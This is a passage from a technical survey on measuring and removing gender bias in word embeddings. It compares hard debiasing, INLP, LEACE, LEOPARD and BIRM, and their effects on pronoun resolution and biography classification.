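These reductions are smaller than they look, because the V-measure falls steeply with the first few errors. If the errors are spread evenly over two clusters of equal size, a V-measure of 0.609 means that about 92% of the words are still in the cluster for their gender, and 0.420 means about 86%. The 92% figure, for the Wikipedia embedding, is almost the same as the 92.5% that Gonen and Goldberg found for hard debiasing in the Google News vectors. A classifier could still identify the former gender lean of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia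 embedding.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) adapts the clustering test to language models that compute a new vector for each use of a word. It clusters the 50 most stereotypically male and the 50 most stereotypically female professions. The paper's debiasing methods failed to separate the professions from their gender associations, although masking first names in the training text worked slightly better than removing gendered words. The paper suggests that names may carry more of the bias than explicitly gendered words.

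### How much of the remainder is bias

The labels in these experiments came from the original vectors, not from people. High scores before debiasing are unsurprising because a classifier that found the direction he − she could reproduce every label. The scores after debiasing are more informative because they show that a word's position along the gender direction is related to its position in the rest of the space.

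Part of this relation may remain because the labels and the debiasing use different directions. Gonen and Goldberg labelled words by their projection onto he − she, but hard debiasing removes g, which combines ten word pairs. The two directions are similar but not identical, so the neutralized words keep a small component along the original he − she, which a classifier could use directly.

Shared topics are probably a larger factor. The most male words in the clustering test included "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman", and the 500 male words also included "teammates" and "knee_surgery". These words come from sports news. The 500 female words included "bra", "burqa", "sew", "mums" and "breastfeeding", which are about clothing or motherhood. A program with no information about gender might still separate the sports words from the words about clothing and motherhood.

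No reasonable debiasing method would move "training_camp" away from "teammates". Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly wanted words about fashion or football to stay together, so the clustering test partly penalizes their method for something it was designed to preserve. Hall Maudslay and colleagues make a similar point about "engineer" and "car". Both words have male associations, but their similarity may have little to do with gender, in which case debiasing should leave it alone.

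A useful control experiment would take a direction unrelated to gender, such as one from formal to informal words, label the most extreme words at both ends, remove the direction and try to recover the labels. If a classifier recovered about 89% of them, the result for gender would mainly reflect that words at the same end of a direction tend to share topics. Gonen and Goldberg did not report such a control.

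Attributing the remaining gender associations to topics rather than stereotypes does not fully defend hard debiasing. Sports words lean male in the news partly because the news covers more male athletes, but a program that screens CVs can use "training_camp" as a cue for men whatever the cause. Still, finding that gender information is recoverable is weaker than finding that bias remains, and *Lipstick on a Pig* treats the two as the same in its title and much of its argument.

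George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, criticize the clustering tests. They point out that a word's stereotype can often be guessed from its ordinary meaning, so it is unclear how widely stereotyped words should be scattered. They propose testing for specific associations that gender produces.

Their example is "handsome" and "engineer". If writers use both words mainly for men, the words will appear together more often than "sentimental" and "engineer", even if nobody believes that engineers are especially handsome. Suppose that a text mentions male engineers twice as often as female ones, and calls the men handsome three times as often. If the text mentioned equal numbers of men and women, the rate at which it called engineers handsome would change by the factor

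(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7

One seventh of the co-occurrence is then due to the excess of male engineers, and debiasing should leave the rest. This gives debiasing a target, which clustering does not provide. Calculating the target requires the training text, not just the vectors.

George and colleagues' method, BIRM, applies this correction to the co-occurrence counts before training. They compared it with swapping gendered words in the text, training GloVe embeddings ten times for each method. Their WEAT tests replaced "he" and "she" with adjectives that people associate with men, such as "tough" and "boastful", or with women, such as "affectionate" and "fussy". The table gives median effect sizes.

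| Association tested | Original | Swapped text | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts with gendered words | 0.901 | −0.734 | 0.200 |
| Mathematics and arts with stereotyped adjectives | 1.306 | 1.382 | 1.137 |
| Science and arts with stereotyped adjectives | 1.289 | 1.346 | 1.152 |
| Professions with stereotyped adjectives | 1.140 | 1.029 | 0.810 |

Swapping reversed the association of mathematics with explicitly male words but barely affected its association with adjectives such as "tough". This is good evidence that a method can remove direct bias while leaving indirect bias. George and colleagues did not test hard debiasing, so the size of its effect on these associations is unknown. The adjectives also do not completely isolate gender, since a text might connect "sympathetic" with "therapist" for reasons unrelated to women.

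One experiment added 32,000 artificial sentences to a real text, using made-up adjectives and nouns that were each assigned a gender. Each adjective and noun of the same gender appeared together 100 times, 90 of them with the matching pronoun. Each mixed pair appeared together 60 times, 30 with "he" and 30 with "she". Because the made-up words have no meaning or topic, any association between the adjectives and nouns comes from how the sentences use gender. If each noun appeared equally often with both pronouns, and the adjectives used with each pronoun stayed the same, the difference between matched and mixed pairs would disappear.

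In the original GloVe vectors, the association between the made-up adjectives and nouns had a median effect size of 1.998, almost the maximum of 2. BIRM lowered it to 1.410. Indirect bias can therefore arise from gender alone, and even BIRM, which targets this bias, removed only part of it. The associations are much stronger in the artificial text than in ordinary writing, so this result does not show how much of the bias remaining in the Google News vectors arises the same way.

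### Explanations for the remainder

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that clusters survive because a few seed pairs do not cover all of gender. Neutral words can still be closer to one word of an unlisted pair than to the other. This probably explains part of the remaining bias, and it would also explain why associations with first names survive better than associations with pronouns.

However, a longer list may not be enough. Swapping gives each gendered word and its counterpart nearly the same neighbours, so the swapped texts come close to the unbiased text that the theorem describes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped thousands of first names as well, yet the classifier still identified which gender most words had originally leaned towards. A report about a training camp still contains both "rookie" and "teammates" after "he" is changed to "she". Vectors trained on such text will keep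 these words close, which is appropriate if they are close because both relate to sport.

Another possible explanation is that the embedding encodes gender non-linearly, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded from their results. Vargas and Cotterell tested this with versions of hard debiasing that remove several kinds of curved component. In the Google News vectors, the classifier's accuracy was between 71.5% and 72.0% after non-linear removal, compared with 70.2% after ordinary removal. The non-linear versions also did no better overall on the other tests. These versions used the same kind of seed pairs, and Vargas and Cotterell accept that a different non-linear method might work, but their results do not support non-linearity as the explanation.

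Hard debiasing may also remove the wrong direction, or too few directions. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) attributes the surviving clusters to a difference between the direction removed and the one along which the bias lies, and computes a new direction from the most gendered words. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) removes another component before hard debiasing and reports that words then cluster by gender less accurately. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) found that direct bias is concentrated in the first principal component, while the associations that WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions.

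## Removing more directions or finding them with a classifier

After hard debiasing, a classifier can still predict which gender most words originally leaned towards. This may be because hard debiasing removes too few directions, because it removes the wrong one, or because no linear method is enough. Researchers have tested all three explanations, mostly by changing how they find the directions and then repeating Gonen and Goldberg's experiments.

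### Removing more principal components

The simplest change is to remove more components of the seed pairs. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, from June 2026, tests this on GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The researchers removed the first k components together, for increasing k, and also removed components individually. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. The seed list from 2016 had ten pairs, so ten components would account for all of its variance, and the list used here must have been longer.

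In all three embeddings, direct bias fell almost to zero after the first removal and stayed there. Removing any other component on its own hardly changed it. The paper interprets this as evidence that direct bias is concentrated in one component, but the result largely follows from the definitions. If the score uses the first component as its gender direction, removing that component sets every projection onto it to zero, while removing another leaves those projections unchanged because PCA's components are perpendicular.

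The WEAT results are more informative because nothing forces them to fall. They changed irregularly and differently in each embedding, sometimes rising after a further removal. The formula for the score explains how this can happen. For vectors of length one, the gap between two sets of names in their association with career and family words is

(X̄ − Ȳ) · (Ā − B̄)

where X̄ and Ȳ are the average vectors of the names, and Ā and B̄ those of the career and family words. Leaving rescaling aside, removing a direction u lowers this score by

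[(X̄ − Ȳ) · u] × [(Ā − B̄) · u]

If the two factors have opposite signs, the score rises. PCA ranks components by how much the seed pairs differ along them, without using the career or family words, so removing a later component can raise or lower the score.

Distortion grew with every direction removed. The average distance that vectors move can only increase with k, and words also kept fewer of their nearest neighbours. The paper's charts rescale these measures, so they show the trend but not its size. For scale, a random vector of length one in 300 dimensions would move by about 0.05 if one direction were removed and by about 0.18 if ten were.

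An earlier experiment also suggests that removing more seed directions is not enough. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed the difference vectors of all ten 2016 pairs from GloVe. A linear classifier could still identify the original gender lean of 80.7% of the words.

### Removing word frequency first

*Double-Hard Debias* proposes that word frequency distorts the gender direction. The researchers trained GloVe on a billion-word corpus, then trained it again with the sentences containing "boy" duplicated. The length of the vector boy − girl changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man − woman, and the angles between boy − girl and the other pairs' difference vectors also shifted noticeably. Duplicating the sentences containing "daughter" had a similar effect.

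Their method tries to remove frequency before gender:

1. Subtract the average of all word vectors from each vector, then run PCA on the result. Earlier research had found that the leading components of a whole vocabulary largely encode frequency.
2. Remove one component, apply hard debiasing, and use k-means to divide the 500 most female and 500 most male words into two clusters.
3. Repeat this for the other candidate components, and choose the one whose removal makes the clusters match gender least.
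4. Remove that component from the whole vocabulary and apply hard debiasing.

This selected the second component in GloVe and the eighth in word2vec. The table gives the percentage of words whose cluster matched their gender label, where 50% is chance.

| Vectors | 100 words per gender | 500 words per gender | 1,000 words per gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GloVe, hard debiasing | 59.0 | 62.1 | 68.1 |
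| GloVe, Double-Hard Debias | 51.5 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| word2vec, original | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| word2vec, hard debiasing | 79.5 | 74.3 | 79.8 |
| word2vec, Double-Hard Debias | 71.0 | 52.3 | 56.7 |

Double-Hard Debias chooses its component by the same clustering test, so the improvement is weaker evidence than it seems. On WEAT, which the method doesn't use to choose the component, it hardly differed from ordinary hard debiasing. In GloVe, the effect size for the association of names with career and family words was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias. In word2vec, the three values were 1.89, 1.80 and 1.73.

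The selection method also doesn't show that the chosen component represents frequency. The eighth component of word2vec could encode a topic that happens to separate female and male words. The clustering test also isn't very stable. Hard debiasing alone scored 62.1% and 74.3% here with 500 words per gender, whereas Gonen and Goldberg found 92.5% in the Google News vectors.

The damage to meaning was small. GloVe's accuracy on a large analogy test fell from 70.8% to 70.4%. On four tests of sorting words into categories, one score rose, two fell and one stayed the same.

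### Learning the directions from labelled words

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that people cannot think of all the ways in which an embedding encodes gender, so the directions should come from the data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Label a large set of words. They took the 7,500 most female and 7,500 most male words in GloVe by projection on he − she, and added 7,500 words with almost no component along it.
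2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. In the simplest case, with two labels, its decision depends on the inner product of the word vector with one direction w.
3. Subtract every vector's projection on w. The classifier now gives every word the same score and is useless.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, remove its direction, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

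Several rounds may be necessary because a classifier may not use all of the difference between female and male words. Suppose the average female word is at (1, 0.5), the average male word is at (−1, −0.5), and the first classifier uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves the averages at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so a second classifier can use the second coordinate.

After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling female from male words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. After ten rounds it was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing the ten seed differences. This is good evidence that the seed pairs miss directions that matter, but the comparison may not be quite equal because a classifier with three labels can use more than one direction per round.

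INLP also did well on some of the other tests. It cut the V-measure of the gender clusters from 1 to 0.003, and the associations of male and female names with careers, mathematics and science were no longer statistically significant. But professions kept many of their gendered neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original lean and its neighbours' lean fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may still count as male on this test simply because it is close to other scientific words.

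A small neural network could still recover gender from the vectors with 85.0% accuracy, although a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the type that Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance. Word vectors may therefore still contain gender information when clustering or a classifier fails to recover it, which further weakens the clustering evidence for Double-Hard Debias.

### One direction from thousands of words

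Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, showed that INLP needs many rounds partly because of how it chooses directions. A support vector machine sets its boundary using the words nearest to it and largely ignores the rest. They instead used the difference between the two groups' average vectors:

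δ = (average of the female-leaning words) − (average of the male-leaning words)

In the example above, δ is (2, 1), and removing it moves both averages to (0, 0) in one step. With three labels, the method removes two such differences. It computes each one in the same way as the difference of seed averages, but with thousands of words in each group.

On the GloVe vectors, mean projection lowered the accuracy of a three-label linear classifier to 34.1%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. INLP, which needed 10 to 15 rounds, lowered it to 34.9%. A nonlinear classifier reached 81.6% after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP. The neighbour correlation for professions was also about the same, at 0.745 after mean projection and 0.734 after INLP.

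INLP did better than mean projection on two kinds of test, but these gains need not come from removing gender. INLP raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings on SimLex-999, a standard test, from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. Its scores were also closer to zero on two of the three WEAT tests. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements when they followed mean projection with projections along random directions.

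A few extreme words can pull an average away from the rest of the group. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also proposed a version based on a kind of median, which resists outliers but is too slow to compute exactly in 300 dimensions.

### Why equal averages defeat linear classifiers

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equal averages are exactly what is needed to block linear classifiers. No linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. "Loss" here means a convex penalty for wrong predictions, such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. The proof has two parts:

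- Suppose the averages are equal. A linear classifier gives the word x the score b + w · x. Because the loss is convex, its average over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Both groups have the same average score, so giving every word that score would do at least as well.
- Suppose the averages differ. Start with the best constant score and add a small multiple of δ · x with the right sign. The scores of the two groups then move apart on average, which lowers the cross-entropy, so the constant guess was not the best available.

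Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. For two groups, if μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ] δ

Like mean projection, LEACE moves each word along δ, but it gives less weight to coordinates that vary widely for other reasons when choosing how far. Suppose that δ = (1, 1), that μ is zero, and that the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 9. The word (0, 3) differs from the mean only in the second coordinate, where values this large are common. Mean projection moves it to (−1.5, 1.5), while LEACE moves it only to (−0.3, 2.7). The average squared change over all words is 5 with mean projection and 1.8 with LEACE.

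The theorem helps explain why removing a direction built from ten seed pairs leaves so much gender information in the embeddings. Hard debiasing makes the female-leaning and male-leaning words equal along g, but the two groups' averages can still differ along any other direction, such as one from clothing to sport. Any such difference lets a linear classifier do better than a constant guess. Averaging over thousands of words finds the overall difference between the groups directly and reduces the influence of any one word's other senses.

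However, the labels in these experiments come from he − she, so the methods still depend on seed words, now on one pair instead of ten. The difference δ also includes any topics that separate the two groups, so removing it weakens contrasts such as the one between sport and clothing. The projection here applies to every word, so "queen" loses some of its gender information unless the user exempts it.

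The guarantee holds for the words used to compute the averages and only approximately for others. Rescaling the vectors to length one afterwards can make the averages unequal again, because it divides each vector by its own length.

It also concerns loss rather than accuracy. Suppose that three female words score −1, −1 and 2 on some direction, and three male words all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at −0.5 classifies five of the six words correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026), a paper on removing attributes from the embeddings of large models, makes a similar point about rankings. In the example above, a male word ranks above a female one in six of the nine possible pairs.

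Equal averages over a whole list can also hide differences within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a linear classifier may fail to recover gender in a dataset of people from many professions but still recover it among the nurses. To reduce this problem when debiasing biographies, they trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, addresses the loss of useful information. Like LEACE, it blocks linear classifiers, but it also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the labels of a chosen task. This makes it less suitable for a general-purpose embedding, whose uses are not known in advance.

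### Whether linear removal is enough

Two groups of words can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that clothing and motherhood words lean female and sports words lean male. Along some direction, clothing words lie at −1, motherhood words at 1 and sports words at 0. If clothing and motherhood words are equally common, the female-leaning and male-leaning words both average 0. Under a convex loss, a linear classifier then cannot do better than a constant guess, but the rule "female if further than 0.5 from zero" classifies every word correctly.

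Vargas and Cotterell's kernel version of hard debiasing was an early attempt to remove such curved patterns. A kernel is a function that gives the inner product two words would have after a mapping into a space with more coordinates, such as products of the original ones. Hard debiasing can be written in terms of inner products, so Vargas and Cotterell could find and remove bias directions in the larger space without computing its coordinates. If κ(z, w) is the kernel and βₖ(w) is a word's component along the k-th bias direction there, the corrected inner product is

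κ(z, w) − Σₖ βₖ(z) βₖ(w)

The result is a new measure of similarity, not a new table of vectors. Converting it back into vectors requires an approximation.

Most kernels did about as well as the linear method, but the Laplace kernel did worse. In GloVe, a classifier could still recover gender for 91.4% of words after removal with the Laplace kernel, compared with 75.7% after linear removal.

Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace is a suitable model of gender bias. Their results show that these kernels find nothing more to remove when they use the same ten seed pairs, but twenty seed words reveal little about curved patterns among thousands of others, so the results do not show that the rest of the vocabulary encodes gender linearly. Some of the kernels may also have been almost linear in practice. For vectors of length one, an RBF kernel with γ = 1/300, a common default in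 300 dimensions, takes values only between 0.987 and 1, a range so small that its curve is nearly straight. Vargas and Cotterell varied the settings and saw little effect, so this may not be the whole explanation.

Two years later, Ravfogel and colleagues, including Vargas and Cotterell, reached a different conclusion using labelled words in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022). They trained a projection and a classifier against each other in the kernel's space, then used a neural network to turn the result back into ordinary vectors. In GloVe, the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel and settings fell from over 99% to between 49% and 75%. But a neural network classifier recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel they had used for debiasing, and a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings from the one used for removal reached 98%.

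The linear and nonlinear versions weakened associations about equally. The WEAT effect size for names with science and the arts fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, including the linear one. Making gender harder for a classifier to recover therefore need not weaken words' associations with it, or vice versa.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts INLP to neural networks. Each round trains a network to predict the attribute, then uses the network's gradient to move each vector towards the boundary where both labels are equally likely. The gradient varies across the embedding space, so different words can move in different directions.

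In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to match the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that minimizes a distance between the groups, and this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. In its most effective form, LEOPARD first applies a version of LEACE and then removes further dimensions.

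One test used 21,996 GloVe words labelled female, male or neutral. After LEACE alone, a neural network could still tell female from male words with 96.3% accuracy. Keeping only 200 of the 300 dimensions lowered this to 65.2%, and keeping only 125 lowered it to 51.8%, close to chance. Two older methods that use neural networks to transform the vectors, FaRM and KRaM, reached 52.7% and 53.7%.

Near-complete removal is therefore possible, at least against the networks tested, but LEOPARD had to delete more than half of the dimensions. This may be partly because the labels are closely tied to topics, so hiding a word's label also hides some information about its topic. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that there is no practical way to protect an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless the way the data arose is known in detail.

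### Recoverable gender, damage and labels

The table compares results on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. "Recovered" is the accuracy of a nonlinear classifier after debiasing. The last column gives the correlation with human similarity ratings before and after debiasing, using SimLex-999 for the first three methods and WordSim-353 for the others.

| Method | Labels needed | Dimensions removed | Recovered | Agreement with ratings |
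|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralizing every word | 10 seed pairs | 1 | 75.7% | 0.302 to 0.298 |
| INLP | 22,500 words | Many, over 35 rounds | 85.0% | 0.373 to 0.489 |
| Mean projection | 22,500 words | 1 or 2 | 81.6% | 0.373 to 0.373 |
| LEACE | 21,996 words | 2 | 96.3% | 0.70 to 0.69 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 21,996 words | 175 | 51.8% | 0.70 to 0.64 |

The percentages can't be used to rank all the methods, because they come from different studies with different classifiers. Vargas and Cotterell trained their classifier on only 1,000 words, while Saillenfest and Lemberger trained theirs on about 10,800. A classifier with more examples can find subtler patterns, which may be why neutralizing looks better than LEACE. The comparison between LEACE and LEOPARD is more reliable because both results come from the same study.

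The strong version of LEOPARD also changed many more of the relations between words than the small drop in the similarity ratings suggests. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured how much of the nearest half of the dataset stayed the same for each word, where 1 means no change and 0.5 is the score expected by chance. LEACE scored 0.94 and the strong version of LEOPARD scored 0.76.

A program can assign the thousands of labels automatically if they come from he − she. Labels based on people's judgements of stereotypes would take much more work, but they would make it clearer that the method removes bias and not just whatever correlates with appearing near "he" or "she" in the text.

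### Correcting the counts instead of projecting

Some methods target indirect stereotypes without removing any direction. BIRM, the method that George and colleagues developed, corrects the co-occurrence counts before training. For each pair of nearby words a and b, it checks whether the surrounding words lean female, male or neither, and records this as s. The probability of finding a and b together can be written as

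P(a, b) = P(b) Σₛ P(a | b, s) P(s | b)

BIRM replaces P(s | b), the mix of contexts in which b appears, with P(s), the mix in the whole corpus. If b is "engineer" and most of its contexts are male, BIRM gives the male contexts less weight and the female ones more. "Engineer" can keep its associations with machines, because those appear in both kinds of context. If the corpus as a whole has more male contexts than female ones, "engineer" will reflect that imbalance, because the correction does not impose an equal split.

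The method uses eight masculine and eight feminine seed words. It scores every other word by how often it appears near each set, so BIRM can classify contexts that contain no explicit gender word. The method damaged meaning only slightly. The median SimLex-999 correlation over ten training runs fell from 0.371 to 0.370, and accuracy on one test of sorting nouns into categories fell from 65.5% to 63.9%.

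BIRM weakened indirect stereotypes but barely affected one of the strongest direct associations, that of names with career and family words. The median effect size for this association was 1.765 originally, 1.705 with BIRM and 1.595 with swapping. BIRM also requires retraining the embedding.

Other methods adjust how a word relates to its neighbours. George and colleagues describe one by James and Alvarez-Melis that tries to make each word equally associated with its masculine and feminine neighbours. RAN-Debias, by Kumar and colleagues, moves words with the same gender lean apart while preserving as much of the original geometry as possible. Both address the problem that Gonen and Goldberg identified more directly than a projection does. But they use gender leans from the original vectors to decide which neighbours to change, so they too can separate words that belong together by topic.

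## Effects on systems that use the debiased vectors

Bias in word vectors affects people only through the systems that use the vectors, such as a program that ranks job applications. Researchers have measured this effect by training the same system with the original vectors and with debiased ones, then comparing its decisions. Hard debiasing made a system for resolving pronouns much fairer but a system for classifying biographies less fair.

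### How a bias could reach a decision

Suppose that a program scores a CV by averaging the vectors of its words and taking the inner product of the average with a vector of weights, a, which it learned from past hiring decisions. Apart from division by the number of words, each word w contributes

a · w = (a · g)(w · g) + a · w⊥

where w⊥ is what remains of w after subtracting its projection on g. If the past decisions favoured men, training can tilt a towards the male end of g. Every word with a gender component then shifts the score, even a word that did not occur in the old CVs.

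Neutralizing sets w · g to zero for neutral words, so the first term disappears. The second term remains, so a penalty learned for "softball" can still carry over to "netball". Gender-specific words such as "she" and "waitress" keep both terms.

Training can also restore what debiasing removed. Some systems keep the word vectors fixed while they learn, but others adjust them along with their own weights. If the program predicts a probability p that the employer invited the applicant, one training step with the usual logarithmic loss changes each word vector in a CV of n words to

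w + η (y − p) a / n

Here y is 1 if the employer invited the applicant and 0 if not, and η is a small step size. The vector moves along a, so if a has a component along g, neutral words become gendered again. Even if the vectors stay fixed, a system can learn from its own data to associate "nurse" with "she", because the vector for "nurse" still differs from those for other occupations.

### Pronoun resolution

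Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, studied systems that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. They wrote a test set, WinoBias, of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. In one sentence, a physician hires a secretary because "he" is overwhelmed with clients. A second version uses "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both versions, but only "he" fits the stereotype. An unbiased system should do equally well on both.

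Sentences like this one, called type 1, require knowledge of the world. In type 2 sentences, the grammar also helps identify the right person. Zhao and colleagues used American labour statistics to decide which occupations counted as stereotypically female or male.

The main system was the best published neural network at the time. The researchers trained it on OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts, after replacing the names in it with placeholders, and they retrained it for each row of the table. The scores are F-scores out of 100, and each gap is the score on stereotyped sentences minus the score on the others.

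| Training | OntoNotes | Type 1: stereotyped / reversed | Gap | Type 2: stereotyped / reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 66.4 | 73.5 / 51.2 | 22.3 | 86.3 / 70.3 | 16.0 |
| Debiased vectors | 66.5 | 67.2 / 59.3 | 7.9 | 81.4 / 82.3 | −0.9 |
| Original vectors, swapped text added | 66.2 | 65.1 / 59.2 | 5.9 | 86.5 / 83.7 | 2.8 |
| Debiased vectors, swapped text added | 66.3 | 63.9 / 62.8 | 1.1 | 81.3 / 83.4 | −2.1 |

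(The paper gives the first gap as 21.3, which does not match the two scores.)

Changing only the vectors removed about two thirds of the type 1 gap and almost all of the type 2 gap, without reducing accuracy on OntoNotes. This is the best evidence that hard debiasing can make an application fairer. The method suits this task because the system has to connect a pronoun with an occupation, and hard debiasing makes each occupation equally close to "he" and "she".

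The remaining 7.9 points probably come from the training text. In OntoNotes, more than 80% of the people identified by a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Adding a copy of the text with the genders swapped narrowed the gap even with the original vectors. With both the swapped copy and the debiased vectors, the gap was no longer statistically significant for either type.

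These results come from the half of WinoBias that Zhao and colleagues used for development. On the other half, they tested only the original system and the fully corrected one, so they did not separately confirm the effect of the vectors alone. They also say that the debiased vectors replaced GloVe without specifying which embeddings were debiased. If they used the released Google News vectors, part of the change could come from switching embeddings rather than from debiasing.

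WinoBias is deliberately difficult. When the researchers swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text, the system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, so it seldom relied on stereotypes when the text contained better clues. Word vectors are also just one source of bias. An older system that used hand-written rules and lists of gender statistics instead of vectors had a type 1 gap of 39.2.

### Occupations in biographies

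Prost and colleagues got the opposite result with hard debiasing when they classified people's biographies by occupation. They used 397,340 biographies from the web, 70% of them for training. Their classifier was a neural network that read each biography forwards and backwards, using 100-dimensional GloVe vectors that stayed fixed during training.

Their fairness measure is the gap between the shares of women and men classified correctly, averaged over 28 occupations. Each occupation has equal weight, so a small one such as paralegal counts as much as a large one such as professor. After training, they also tested how well a simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the network's last internal layer.

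| Method | Accuracy | Average gap | Gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.818 | 0.091 | 86% |
| Standard hard debiasing | 0.807 | 0.119 | 88% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 0.804 | 0.070 | 68% |
| Every word neutralized, pairs equalized | 0.817 | 0.069 | 66% |
| Pairs equalized only | 0.817 | 0.080 | not reported |

Standard hard debiasing widened the gap by about 30% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Prost and colleagues tested their explanation, that neutral words had been masking the signal from words such as "she", by averaging the gender components of the words in each biography. With the original vectors, the averages for women (−0.138) and men (−0.166) were close, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. When the researchers included only gender-specific words, the sign of the average clearly separated women from men.

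Neutralizing every word and equalizing the pairs reduced the gap about as much as deleting gendered words did, and lowered accuracy much less. The paper's counts of women and men in each occupation explain most of the 66% in the last column, which seems high for vectors that should contain no gender. (The column headings for women and men seem to be swapped, since they imply ten times as many male nurses as female ones.) Based on these counts, someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess their gender correctly about 63% of the time. A system that classifies occupations well will therefore always reveal some gender information.

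Each figure is a single value with no range from repeated training, so small differences, such as that between 0.069 and 0.070, mean little. The contrast with pronoun resolution is easier to explain. On WinoBias, the bias lies partly in the vectors of the occupation words, which debiasing changes. A biography, however, contains "she" or "he" many times, and hard debiasing deliberately leaves the gender component of those pronouns in place, so the system can still learn from its training data which occupations go with each pronoun.

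### Whether vector scores predict application bias

Testing an application takes much more work than calculating a WEAT score, so many researchers report only the score. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether a lower WEAT score goes with a fairer system.

They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and used two methods to make versions with more and less bias. In the first, they deleted up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fit or contradict a stereotype. In the second, they used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. For each version, they calculated WEAT scores, trained a system on the vectors while keeping them fixed, and measured the system's gaps in precision and recall between groups.

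The systems resolved pronouns in WinoBias or detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For the English tweets, the researchers compared hate speech against women with hate speech against men. For the Spanish tweets, they examined hate speech against women and against migrants.

Across hundreds of trained systems, no correlation between WEAT scores and the systems' bias held in all conditions. WEAT correlated moderately and positively with the WinoBias gaps for word2vec, but there was no such correlation for fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation between WEAT and the recall gap was positive among the Attract-Repel versions and negative among the versions with altered training text, so the combined data showed no relationship. The Spanish tests showed no positive relationship overall.

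Even the choice of training program could reverse the bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but it was 4 points lower with unmodified word2vec vectors.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test hard debiasing. They expected it to change WEAT scores but not application bias, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves clusters of gendered words intact. The WinoBias results contradict this expectation for pronoun resolution, where replacing the vectors greatly changed the gap.

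### Matching the words to the task

The WEAT tests in that study compared words for careers and family, mathematics and the arts, or science and the arts, while WinoBias tests particular jobs. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings and took the word lists from the application tests. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female jobs, and the pronouns "he" and "him" versus "she" and "her".

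| Application test | Rank correlation with WEAT, matched words | Rank correlation with WEAT, standard words |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The earlier null result for WinoBias therefore came largely from comparing different biases. However, Katô and Miyao used the matched words not only to measure bias but also to make the embeddings more or less biased. With the standard lists, they mainly moved words about subjects such as mathematics and the arts, which may have barely affected the jobs in WinoBias. The contrast suggests that reducing bias in one set of words does not necessarily reduce it in another.

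Matching the words made little difference for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word does not make a whole tweet hateful. WinoBias and WEAT both depend on which of a few words go together, but a hate speech detector has to judge a complete message.

Despite the strong correlation, the WinoBias gap was still about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the matched WEAT score was 0. A developer could use WEAT to rank embeddings for this task, but a score of zero is not evidence that the system is fair.

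### What a weak correlation leaves open

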